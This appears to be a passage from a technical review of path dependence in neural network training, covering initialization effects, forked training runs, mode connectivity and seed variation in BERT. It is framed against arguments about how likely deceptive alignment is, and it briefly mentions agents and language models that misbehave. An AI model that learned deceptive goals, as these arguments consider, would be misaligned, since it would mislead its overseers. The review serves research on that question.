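The rate of change of u² − v² is 2u·du/dt − 2v·dv/dt, and the two terms cancel, so u² − v² keeps its starting value throughout training. A run that starts at (1,0) ends at about (1.27, 0.79), and one that starts at (2,0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49). The final weights therefore depend on the starting point, but uv = 1 in both cases, so both networks compute f(x) = x for every input. The two runs show path dependence only if we compare their weights rather than their outputs.

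Weight decay removes the trace in the weights as well, because u² − v² then shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). Finite steps also erode the trace, because one step of size η multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²(1 − uv)². With η = 0.1 and an error of 1, each step shrinks u² − v² by 1%. This erosion stops when the error reaches zero, but training on small random batches keeps producing errors, so the erosion continues. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, the part of the erosion that comes from batches of size b grows as η²K/b over K steps, while in Adam the erosion grows as ηK, which is usually much faster.

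In slightly larger models, the starting point can change the function itself. Woodworth and colleagues studied a model in which each input xᵢ has the coefficient

βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ²

where pᵢ and qᵢ are weights that all start at the same value α. The output, the sum of βᵢxᵢ, starts at zero and can become any linear function of the inputs. An ordinary linear model can compute the same functions, so any difference in the result must come from how training moves through the weights.

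The starting scale α determines which exact fit training reaches. As α becomes very large, training becomes lazy and finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which uses many inputs. As α approaches zero, training finds the fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which tends to rely on few inputs. This happens because each weight grows at a rate proportional to its current size. From a small start, growth is nearly exponential, so the coefficient with the steepest gradient becomes much larger than the others before they have grown noticeably.

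For a single example, gradient flow ends at βᵢ = 2α²·sinh(cxᵢ), with c set so that the model fits the example. The table uses the input (2,1) with answer 2.

| Starting scale α | Final coefficients | Output on (2,1) | Output on (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | (0.80, 0.40) | 2 | 0.40 |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.39) | 2 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | (0.95, 0.10) | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | (0.995, 0.01) | 2 | 0.01 |

All four models fit the training example perfectly, but they give very different outputs for an input that contains only the second feature. Such differences can determine whether a model generalises. Woodworth and colleagues studied problems where only r of d possible inputs affect the right answer. With a very small starting scale, the number of examples needed grows roughly as r·log d. In the lazy regime it grows as d, so when many inputs are irrelevant, a lazy model can fit all its data and still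 learn almost nothing useful.

Besides the overall scale of the starting weights, their relative sizes influence the result when training is lazy, but this influence disappears as the overall scale approaches zero. In this model, lazy training is therefore more sensitive to the details of the starting weights than training from very small weights, even though very small weights change more relative to their initial size.

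The order of the examples still makes no difference under gradient flow. For any order, the final coefficients have the form 2α²·sinh(sᵢ), where the list s is a combination of the training inputs, and only one set of coefficients of that form fits the data exactly. The linear result therefore also holds in this non-linear model, although the model no longer ends at the exact fit nearest to its starting weights. Woodworth and colleagues showed that distance in weight space correctly predicts the end point when the scale is very small or very large, but not in between.

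### Wide networks that learn features

A network can be infinitely wide without being lazy. In a network with one hidden layer of H neurons, dividing the output by √H gives the lazy limit, where features stay fixed. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes dividing by H instead. Each neuron then contributes less to the output, so it has to change more to correct an error, and its features change during training.

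Yang and Hu extended this to deeper networks. They considered all the ways in which the size of the weights, the random starting values and the step size could depend on a network's width. Some choices make training diverge, and others leave the network's function unchanged. They proved that under every other choice, either the network's features change by an amount that doesn't vanish as the width grows, or training follows a fixed kernel in the limit, but never both. The theorem covers fully connected networks with certain smooth activation functions, trained for a number of steps that doesn't grow with the width. The usual default settings lead to the kernel limit when the steps are small enough to keep training stable, but Yang and Hu found a modest change that lets the network learn features.

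In the feature-learning limits, the untrained network outputs zero on every input, and its function at each later step is deterministic. Two runs with different seeds therefore produce the same function throughout training if they receive the same examples in the same order. Seeds agree more closely than in the ordinary kernel limit, and the network doesn't have to be lazy. The theorem holds the order of examples fixed, so it doesn't show that a different order would give the same function.

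In the kernel limit, a network's current function, the next example and the step size determine its function after the next step, regardless of how the network came to compute its current function. In feature-learning networks, that history can also matter, as a counterexample by Yang and Hu shows. It compares two networks that both output zero everywhere. The first is untrained, and an ordinary training step changes its function. The second was trained earlier on specially chosen inputs with very large steps, which pushed all its neurons into a range where they no longer respond, so the same training step has no effect on it.

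The counterexample is artificial and doesn't show how often ordinary training creates such hidden differences. Pretraining is a more realistic case, since it can produce useful features that later training builds on even if developers discard the original output layer. For Word2Vec, an early method of representing words as lists of numbers, Yang and Hu found that the kernel limit gave US cities and states essentially random representations, while networks that learned features separated the two groups. The infinitely wide feature-learning network did best at completing word analogies, and finite networks approached its performance as they became wider.

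In these limits, therefore, training runs with different seeds agree perfectly, but earlier training can still have lasting effects. This is evidence against Hebbar and Hubinger's guess that the different properties of path dependence go together, at least for idealised networks. Experiments are needed to determine how consistent real networks become as they grow.

### Training as random sampling

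The work by Mingard and colleagues that Hubinger cited suggests that training could also have low path dependence if gradient descent acts roughly as a Bayesian sampler. Such a sampler draws weights θ with probability proportional to ρ(θ)·exp(−L(θ)), where ρ is the distribution of starting weights and L is the loss. If training did this, a solution's chance of appearing would depend on how much of weight space it occupies and not on the route taken to reach it, although separate runs could still draw different solutions. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) states the strongest form of this claim and describes it as likely false for real networks. The main limitation is time, because even gradient descent with noise added to make it a true sampler would need an unrealistically long run before its starting point stopped mattering. In *Almost Bayesian*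 (2025), Hennick and De Baerdemacker argue only that late in training the weights follow a modified Bayesian distribution over the regions they can reach locally. Path dependence is still possible under this claim, because earlier training may determine which regions those are. Direct comparisons are still small. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), networks trained by gradient descent generalised better than randomly sampled networks with the same training accuracy, but this advantage generally shrank as the training set grew to its maximum of 600 examples.

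## Experiments that fork a training run

Proofs about idealised networks can't show when an ordinary network's outcome becomes fixed. Researchers study this by forking a run. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Train a network to some step t.
2. Copy it.
3. Introduce a difference, either by giving the copies different random noise from then on (such as different data orders) or by slightly changing one copy's weights.
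4. Train both copies to the end.
5. Measure the loss barrier between the finished copies.

One fork gives only one barrier, so the experimenter repeats the procedure for many values of t. Suppose training lasts 100 epochs (passes through the data), and copies made at epochs 0, 2, 5 and 20 end with barriers of 80, 40, 1 and 0 percentage points of error. Noise after epoch 2 can still send the copies into different basins but noise after epoch 5 can't, so training must have fixed the network's basin between those epochs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes this barrier test as a standard way to compare forked runs.

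### When image networks settle on a basin

Frankle and colleagues forked five image networks. After the fork, each copy saw the pictures in a different order and with different random alterations. When the fork came before any training, only the smallest network, LeNet, ended in the same basin both times. For the other four, the error of the blended networks rose to the level of random guessing. All five became stable to this noise fairly early in training:

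| Network | Training pictures | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for error on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step the researchers tried. When a network becomes stable therefore depends on which data the experimenter uses to measure the barrier.

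Copies that separate late also have less time to move apart, which could make any network look stable late in training. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, giving every pair of copies a full-length training run after the fork. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

Two copies can both be accurate despite a high barrier between them. ResNet-20's accuracy varied by only about 0.1 percentage points between starting weights, yet blends of two such networks did no better than chance. Heavily pruned networks, though, matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable to noise. The team made these networks by deleting most of a trained network's weights, resetting the rest to earlier values and training again. The pruned ResNet-20 lost about 3 percentage points of accuracy if the remaining weights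 were reset to their starting values, but not if they were reset to values from slightly later in training.

*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of fork to study what else changes while a network settles on its basin. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the barrier between copies fell almost to zero if the fork came after the first two or three epochs of 200. The network's tangent kernel, which describes how learning about one picture affects its answers on others, changed rapidly during those epochs and kept changing slowly and steadily afterwards. The team called the first period chaotic and found the same pattern in several other image networks.

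They also tested how close the rest of training is to the linear case. After training a network normally for a certain number of epochs, they replaced it with its linear approximation around the current weights and trained only that. Three or four epochs of normal training were enough to cut the approximation's final error to a third or less of what it was when they started from random weights. The approximation matched the accuracy of ordinary training only after 30 to 90 epochs of normal training. Step size accounts for much of this gap. When trained with very small steps, the full network outperformed the linear approximation only if the switch came within the first few epochs, around the time the barrier disappeared.

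"Near-linear" is therefore a fair description of training after the chaotic phase if steps are small, but a less accurate one at the step sizes developers normally use.

Copies in the same basin still disagreed on some test pictures. Fort and colleagues counted the pictures that two copies labeled differently and divided by the number expected if their mistakes were independent. By this measure, copies from the same basin disagreed less than copies from different basins. They also disagreed less the later the fork came, even for forks made long after the barrier had reached zero. Training therefore settled on a basin fairly suddenly, but the range of networks it could still produce within that basin narrowed much more gradually.

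*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) also gives evidence of finer divisions within a basin. The researchers forked training runs of ResNet-110, a deeper network, on CIFAR-100, and measured the loss and its curvature (how sharply it bends) along the line between finished copies. Regions of high curvature still separated copies that had forked late enough to have no loss barrier between them. The network's final region may therefore become fixed later than the disappearance of the loss barrier suggests.

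### The effect of a single weight

In these experiments, the copies receive different noise at every step after the fork. A large barrier could mean that the network was very sensitive at step t, or just that many later differences added up. Kwok and colleagues separated the two possibilities by giving both copies the same noise, so they differed only in one change to the weights at step t. Without that change, the copies stayed identical to the end.

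The team changed the weights using either the gradient from a randomly chosen batch of examples, which imitates an extra training step, or random noise spread across the weights. They expressed the size of each change relative to the network's weights at initialization, so a 1% change had about one hundredth of the overall magnitude of the starting weights.

The main experiments trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. A change of 0.01% at the start of training produced a large barrier between the finished networks. Changes of this scale were then applied to fewer and fewer weights, and even changing a single weight produced a barrier. That single-weight change is smaller than the rounding differences that hardware can introduce between runs. Two runs with the same seed may therefore end in different basins unless the hardware gives exactly repeatable results.

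This extreme sensitivity faded quickly. The same changes led to much smaller barriers when the team made them 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125. Training was still in its warm-up then, a period in which the step size grows to its full value, so the network became more stable even as its steps got larger. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10% of the initialization scale produced any barrier. Frankle and colleagues had found when ordinary training noise stops mattering, and these results show that resistance to larger disturbances keeps growing after that.

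At the start of training, changing the network with either random noise or a gradient caused high barriers. Later, the network was more stable to random noise than to a gradient of the same size. A network that is stable to one kind of change may therefore be unstable to another, so the claim that "the outcome is fixed by step t" applies only to a particular size and kind of change.

Differences in neuron order do not seem to explain these barriers. When Kwok and colleagues matched one copy's neurons to the other's, the barriers did not shrink. They thought the matching algorithm was unlikely to have missed a better match, because the same method partly reduces barriers between networks that start from different weights, whereas these copies started from the same weights.

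Two other measurements suggest that the copies had learned somewhat different functions. Pairs with higher barriers had less similar internal representations. Averaging the outputs of two copies also improved test accuracy more when their representations differed more, as one would expect if the copies made different mistakes. This second pattern was absent when the team fine-tuned vision transformers, a newer type of image network, on CIFAR-100.

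The team then tried to make the start of training less sensitive. A wider, shallower network with a similar number of weights was the most stable, as the theory of very wide networks suggests. Making the warm-up ten times longer also helped, and combining the two worked better than either alone. But a small change at initialization still produced a barrier. Training was less stable with the Adam optimizer than with plain gradient descent. The paper's results on batch size and weight decay are not safe to rely on, because the main text says that larger batches increase stability and weight decay reduces it, while an appendix says the opposite.

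The term "butterfly effect" fits these results only loosely. In a textbook chaotic system, a small difference grows exponentially, but neither the distance between the copies' weights nor the barrier between them did.

### Forks during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually starts from a pretrained network, which has already left its chaotic phase. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were generally far more stable than randomly initialized ones. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, then perturbed it while fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10. From late checkpoints, changes of up to 1% of the initialization scale produced no measurable barrier. The weights still ended up about 40 apart, whether the change was 1% or a thousand times smaller, but the network stayed in its basin. Checkpoints from very early in pretraining gave barriers more like those of a network trained from scratch.

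More pretraining did not always lower the barrier in language models. The team fine-tuned MultiBERT, a reproduction of BERT with published checkpoints, on five language tasks, starting from 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pretraining. For QNLI and RTE, which test whether one text answers or follows from another, the barriers were largest when fine-tuning started from the final checkpoint. Across the five tasks, a change early in fine-tuning consistently led to a larger barrier than a later change.

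They suggested that the model had overfitted its pretraining data and become brittle. They noted that, before fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was less accurate on these tasks than the earlier ones, scoring 44% on QNLI against 52% and 54%. This is weak evidence, because all three scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no task. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was the most accurate, at 91% against 89% and 84%, even though it was less stable.

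OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, also had higher barriers when fine-tuning started from later checkpoints. The team fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion words or word fragments of pretraining. A vision transformer with an extra round of training on ImageNet also had barriers about ten times higher than the same model without it, but this compares only one pair of models.

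Fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model don't necessarily end in the same basin. Stability increased during each run but did not reliably carry over to the next task.

### Forks of language models during pretraining

Three studies from 2026 forked language models during pretraining. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the lasting effect of one piece of text. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, four from each of eight seeds. In each group of four, they left one run unchanged and replaced a single row of text in the other three, in the 256-row batch at step 200 of 9,536. The new row contained a short passage about a real person, a similar passage about an invented person, or random characters. Everything else about the four runs was the same, and their weights were identical bit for bit before the replacement.

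Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two readable passages predicted it measurably better than models that had seen the other. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect this advantage. The weights hardly differed at first, then drifted apart for thousands of steps. Their final distance from the unaltered run was 44% of the distance between runs with different seeds. That distance was about the same whether the row contained readable text or random characters, so the lasting change in the weights apparently did not depend on what the text said.

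The average barrier was 3% of the barrier between seeds, so Speck and Shepard concluded that the text had moved the model within its basin. That conclusion may be too strong, because the barrier was small but not zero, at about 0.15 on a final loss of roughly 3.2. Comparing it with the barrier between seeds also makes it look smaller, because networks that start from different weights have a large barrier between them. They arrange their neurons differently even when they compute similar functions. A safer conclusion is that one row of text, 2% of the way into training, mattered far less than the choice of seed.

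The result also depended heavily on when it was measured. The gap in training loss between altered and unaltered runs shrank for the first ten steps after the replacement, so an experimenter who stopped at step 210 would have concluded that the disturbance was dying out. The gap then grew more than a hundredfold over the next hundred or so steps before slowly declining.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, compared the copies' predictions instead of measuring barriers. They trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and forked it at ten checkpoints, again giving both copies identical data. At step 2,000, they changed one copy's weights by a nominal 0.00001. After 200 more steps, the copies' top predictions for the next word or word fragment differed 36% of the time, and their answers differed on 16% of benchmark questions. Fewer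 than 1% of the longer passages they generated matched exactly, even though the copies had almost the same loss.

The same change at step 4,000 had far less effect. After 1,000 further steps, copies forked at step 2,000 differed on about 27% of next-word predictions, while copies forked at step 4,000 differed on 1% to 1.5%.

Average loss can hide changes in predictions because many of the changed predictions were near-ties. If a model gives one word a probability of 31% and another 30%, a tiny shift can reverse their order while hardly affecting the loss. Changed benchmark answers can also cancel out. In one test, 28 of 200 answers changed, but accuracy stayed at exactly 56%. The differences grow in long passages because one different word changes the context for every word after it.

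This does not necessarily contradict the finding that networks settle early, even though step 2,000 is 40% of the way through the run. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the copies were in different basins, and they compared the step-2,000 copies before training had finished. The copies could have disagreed while in the same basin, or the rest of training could have removed their differences. The smaller effect at step 4,000 may also be due largely to the learning rate, which sets the size of each step and was lower by then. Across the ten checkpoints, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.98 with how far the copies' updates later diverged, compared with 0.64 for the team's own measure of sensitivity.

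The Adam optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, and changing these averages had about as much effect as changing the weights. Two copies with identical weights can therefore develop differently if their averages differ. The effect was much weaker in OLMo-1B, where copies disagreed on about 2.3% of next-word predictions after 1,000 steps, although only 64% of their longer passages matched exactly. OLMo-1B was larger, but it also had a different training recipe and far more prior training, so the comparison doesn't show that size made it more stable.

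Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, forked small language models that read text one character at a time, then gave the copies different data orders. The later the fork, the less the copies' predictions differed, and the decline followed a power law. This resembles the gradual narrowing that Fort and colleagues saw in image networks. Measured by predictions, the outcome may not become fixed at any single step.

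### Basins and learned rules

Forking can show when training settles into a basin, but the loss barrier between the copies doesn't show which rule the network has learned. The changed predictions in language models are closer to behaviour, but switching between two words that were almost equally likely is a much smaller change than having a different goal.

A more direct experiment would fork a CoinRun agent at several points in training, train the copies to the end with the coin in its usual place, and then test them with the coin moved. If copies from an early fork sometimes differed in whether they went for the coin, while copies from a late fork always agreed, the agent must have settled on its rule between the two forks. This could happen when the loss barrier disappears, but it could also happen before or after. If even the earliest copies all ran to the right, the choice of basin would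 have made no difference to this behaviour.

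## Comparisons of finished runs: different weights, same behaviour?

Two copies of a network that end in different basins may still behave identically, since they could compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. They could also have learned different rules. Researchers compare networks from separate, finished runs to find out which is the case.

### Reordering the neurons

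Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that gradient descent nearly always ends in the same basin, if the order of neurons is ignored. If they are right, suitably reordering one network's neurons should remove the loss barrier between it and another network trained on the same task. *REPAIR* (2022) states the conjecture formally only for sufficiently wide networks.

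Testing the conjecture means finding the right order of neurons, and a network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible orders. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) presents three methods that avoid checking them all. The fastest takes one layer at a time and pairs each neuron in the first network with a neuron in the second, choosing the pairing that makes the weights most alike. It repeats this across the layers until nothing improves, usually within minutes. Another method matches neurons by their activity, and the third, which is much slower, adjusts the order to lower the loss of the blended network.

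All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, matching by weights left a barrier between ResNet-20 networks of standard width, but the barrier shrank as the networks got wider and eventually reached zero. On ImageNet, reordering cut the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that wider networks would remove the rest, but they didn't test this. They also couldn't find an order that removed the barrier between networks early in training.

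When a barrier survives reordering in a network of realistic width, nobody can rule out that a better order exists, because there are too many to check. Blending the networks also weakens the signal. If two matched neurons vary equally in activity and have a correlation of 0.6, their average has only (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80%, of the original variance, and this weakening can add up over many layers. *REPAIR* describes this collapse in variance and rescales the neurons' activity to correct it. Some of the remaining barrier may still be real. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports a notable barrier between convolutional image networks after reordering, and interprets it as a sign that training with large steps explores a genuinely diverse set of solutions.

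The successes also don't establish that all the networks can be placed in one basin. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes the weak claim that any two networks can be lined up by reordering their neurons from the strong claim that each network has a single order that lines it up with all the others at once. A pairwise test like the one in *Git Re-Basin* supports only the weak claim, because even if B and C each line up with A, a barrier may still separate B from C until they are reordered again.

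Even where the conjecture holds, it depends on the training algorithm. Ainsworth and colleagues hand-built solutions that no reordering of units could connect. Gradient descent apparently doesn't produce such solutions, which is some evidence for the low path-dependence view, at least for wide image networks.

### Transformers

Reordering neurons often fails to match up two transformers, the design behind modern language models, because their weights can differ in more ways while computing the same function. One part of a transformer multiplies two sets of weights, called queries and keys. If each set were a single number, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 would give the same product as a query weight of 1 and a key weight of 6, so the two networks would compute the same function. But halfway between them the weights are 1.5 and 4.5, and their product is 6.75 instead of 6. Reordering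 can't fix this because the neurons are already in the same order and the weights differ only in scale.

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) therefore allowed rotations and other transformations that leave the function unchanged. With these they found paths with little or no barrier between separately trained GPT-2 models, and between separately trained vision transformers. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) transformed both networks instead of only one. They report barriers near zero on Wikipedia text for language models with 160 million weights, and small barriers for models with over a billion.

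So a good part of the apparent difference between separately trained transformers comes from how the weights encode the function. This weakens any argument that the runs learned different things if it is based only on their having ended in different basins.

The runs may still have learned different things. A barrier of zero means that the average loss stays low along the line between the aligned networks, on data like the training data. After Ainsworth and colleagues aligned two MNIST networks, the test loss was lower halfway along the line than at either end. Because the losses differ, the networks on that line can't all compute the same function. None of these measurements show how the aligned networks would behave on unfamiliar inputs.

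### When better scores are luck

A second argument for convergence concerns accuracy. Runs with different seeds usually get slightly different test scores, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a run found a better solution. Keller Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates real differences from luck. Suppose two networks would each classify about 90% of all possible pictures correctly, but make different mistakes. One could easily score 91% and the other 89% on a test set of 1,000 pictures, but the gap would almost disappear on a million.

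Jordan's main conclusion was that standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet gives networks whose accuracy hardly varies once this luck is removed. He used the same approach on two sizes of BERT, fine-tuning each 1,000 times on MRPC, a task about whether two sentences mean the same thing:

| | Spread on the test set | Estimated real spread |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
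| BERT-Large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

The spreads are standard deviations, so they must be squared to compare shares of the variance. For BERT-Base, only about 7% of the variance came from real differences between runs. The top 15% of runs on one set of examples beat the average by 0.09 points on another. For BERT-Large, the share was about 86%, so some runs had learned the task better than others and would have ranked roughly the same on a second test set. Accuracy on the training distribution therefore doesn't always converge, even with identical data and pretrained weights.

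When performance does converge across runs, as with BERT-Base, the networks are equally good on average but not identical. Their test scores vary by chance only because they get different examples wrong.

### Similar representations

Networks might also come to represent the world in similar ways, as Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They compared many image and language models by measuring how often two models had the same nearest neighbours for a given picture or caption. More capable models had more similar representations, even when one had learned from pictures and the other from text. They suggested that this happens because all the models are modelling the same underlying reality.

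The agreement between image and language models was far from complete, and some of it may come from how it was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrected similarity scores for chance agreement, which tends to be higher in bigger networks. After this correction, the evidence for convergence was much weaker for overall geometry than for which items are near neighbours.

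Networks with similar representations may also use different features to make decisions, which matters for path dependence. For example, two CoinRun agents could represent the coin and the right-hand wall in the same way, yet one could head for the coin and the other for the wall.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known evidence against convergence comes from a direct test of behaviour. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model must classify each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that outputs the answer.

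On new MNLI examples, the copies behaved very similarly. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two gave the same label on 93.1% of examples on average. Similar accuracy alone doesn't explain this agreement, because two classifiers that are each 84% accurate could disagree on up to 32% of examples, and would agree on only about 72% if their mistakes were independent. The copies' errors were mostly on the same examples. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all 100 were wrong on another 526. On the remaining 28%, at least one copy was right and at least one was wrong.

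The team then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This works well enough on MNLI but fails on pairs like those below, where the first sentence never implies the second. Guessing would score 50%.

| Type of pair | Example | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
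| Subject and object swapped | The judge thanked the actor. / The actor thanked the judge. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge near the actor thanked the chef. / The chef thanked the actor. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The judge thanked the actor whom the chef called. / The actor thanked the chef. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The judge thanked the actor and the chef. / The actor thanked the chef. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
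| Passive | The judge was thanked by the actor. / The judge thanked the actor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Two copies that seem interchangeable from their MNLI scores can thus give opposite answers to a question most people would find trivial. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses this result as evidence for the high path-dependence view, which seems fair for the first four rows.

In the last row, however, every copy failed on passives, so the seed made almost no difference there. McCoy and colleagues describe performance as reasonably consistent in five of HANS's six main categories. In three of those five, the shortcut gives the right answer and all the copies did well. In the other two, it gives the wrong answer and no copy scored above 24%. The range of 0% to 66% comes from one type of sentence within the most variable category.

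The range may also exaggerate how different the copies are inside. The examples of each type are very similar, so a slight change in how much weight a network gives to shared words could flip its answer on many of them. Even the best copy scored only 16 points above guessing on swapped sentences, so none had really mastered the grammar.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many low points that attract the network about equally, so small chance differences determine which one it reaches. They also cited earlier experiments on artificial tasks. In one, 50 networks all scored above 99% on familiar data, but their scores on a new kind of input ranged from near zero to over 90%. In another, researchers trained 100 networks of each of six designs on data that fitted two rules equally well. Some designs consistently led to the same rule, while others led to different rules in different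 runs. This suggests that path dependence, at least by this measure, depends partly on the network's design.

### Basins with different rules

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested whether these behavioural differences show up in weight space by blending the weights of the same 100 copies of BERT in pairs. There was generally little barrier between two copies that both did well on the word-overlap part of HANS, or between two that both did badly. Barriers between the two groups, measured on ordinary MNLI examples, were large.

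To sort all 100 copies, they measured the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair, and let a clustering algorithm divide the copies into two groups:

| | Copies | Average on MNLI | Average on word-overlap pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger cluster | 88 | 84.4% | 30.1% |
| Smaller cluster | 12 | 83.9% | 9.6% |

The 12 copies in the smaller cluster behaved as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words. Those in the larger cluster took account of sentence structure, but this led to a different mistake. They tended to treat a sentence as implying any complete clause inside it, so that "If the judge slept, the actor left" would imply "The judge slept". Neither cluster followed the rule the task's designers intended.

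The barriers don't seem to come from the order of the neurons. When the team ran the *Git Re-Basin* method on these copies, it didn't reorder the neurons. This makes sense, since all the copies started from the same pretrained network. However, the method may have missed a better order.

In this case the outcomes cluster, which is one of the possibilities Hebbar and Hubinger listed. The clusters seem to be stable. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned another 100 copies of BERT to recognise duplicate questions, and compared them at three stages. Copies near the middle of either cluster moved closer to its centre as training went on, while some copies near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one. A developer inspecting the runs partway through could therefore have predicted the final cluster for many of them. The barriers on the training data alone were also informative,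 so a developer with enough runs could notice a split before having any test that explains it.

The match between basins and rules is looser than later summaries imply. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) calls the split by word-overlap score essentially equivalent to the split by basin. But scores within the larger cluster varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 11 points. Based on the two clusters' averages, spreads and sizes, cluster membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance in scores, and the rest is variation among copies in the same basin. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the relationship is continuous, with copies near the boundary behaving a bit like those on the other side.

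The evidence from their other tasks is weaker. On the duplicate-question task, the two clusters scored 43.6 and 42.4 out of 100 on the unfamiliar test. That gap is small, and scores on the familiar test separated the clusters more clearly. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, 47 of 48 copies shared a basin. The exception did better than all the others on unfamiliar sentences, but a single network is not much evidence.

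Two changes to training made the clusters fade. The first was to use RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer with a slightly different recipe. Its fine-tuned copies did much better on the word-overlap pairs and formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as high as before. The second was to train BERT's final layer alone before training the whole network, which lowered the barriers a great deal. With the rest of the network frozen, training the final layer has a single best solution, so all the runs begin the second phase from much the same place. This simple change of procedure can apparently help developers get more consistent results.

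### Two ways to add

In the studies described so far, networks that had learned different rules gave different answers on some test. Networks can also reach the same answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked inside small networks that had learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face (on a 12-hour clock, 10 + 6 = 4).

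The networks placed each number at a point on a circle. From there, some of them used what the paper calls the clock algorithm. It adds the two angles, by multiplying coordinates:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

A matching formula gives the sine, and together they fix the position of the answer.

Other networks used the pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock. So does the midpoint between 12 and 4, a pair that also adds up to 4. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies towards 8 o'clock, on the same line through the centre. Each such line corresponds to one answer, so a network can slice the circle like a pizza and read off the sum. The method is weak when the numbers are nearly opposite each other, since their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet.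 The midpoint's distance from the centre, for a circle of radius 1, is

|cos((a − b)/2)|

Networks compensate by using several circles, with the numbers arranged differently on each.

Small changes to the network's design or starting weights could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks used several in parallel. This complicates Hubinger's argument from grokking, because there may be more than one exact solution. Every run gives the same final answers, but someone who had studied the circuits in one network could be quite wrong about those in the next.

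Whether this counts as high path dependence depends on the property in question. Modular addition has a small, fixed set of inputs, so networks that get all of them right give the same answer on every possible input. On a task with an open-ended range of inputs, two algorithms that agree throughout training might still give different answers on new inputs.

### Agreement on and off the training distribution

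These results suggest that separate runs agree on data like the training data and disagree more on data unlike it. The 100 copies of BERT are the clearest example. There is good reason to expect other examples, because training pushes every run towards the same answers on the training data, but nothing pushes the runs to agree on other data.

Several results don't fit this pattern. BERT-Large runs varied even on their own training distribution. Liu and colleagues' forked language models often predicted different next words in ordinary text, though in many of these cases the top candidates were nearly tied. Runs can also behave alike on unfamiliar inputs, even when they are all wrong. Every copy of BERT failed on passives, CoinRun agents ran past the coin with one seed after another, and changing the training schedule seems to have made little difference to Zhang and colleagues' misbehaving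 language models.

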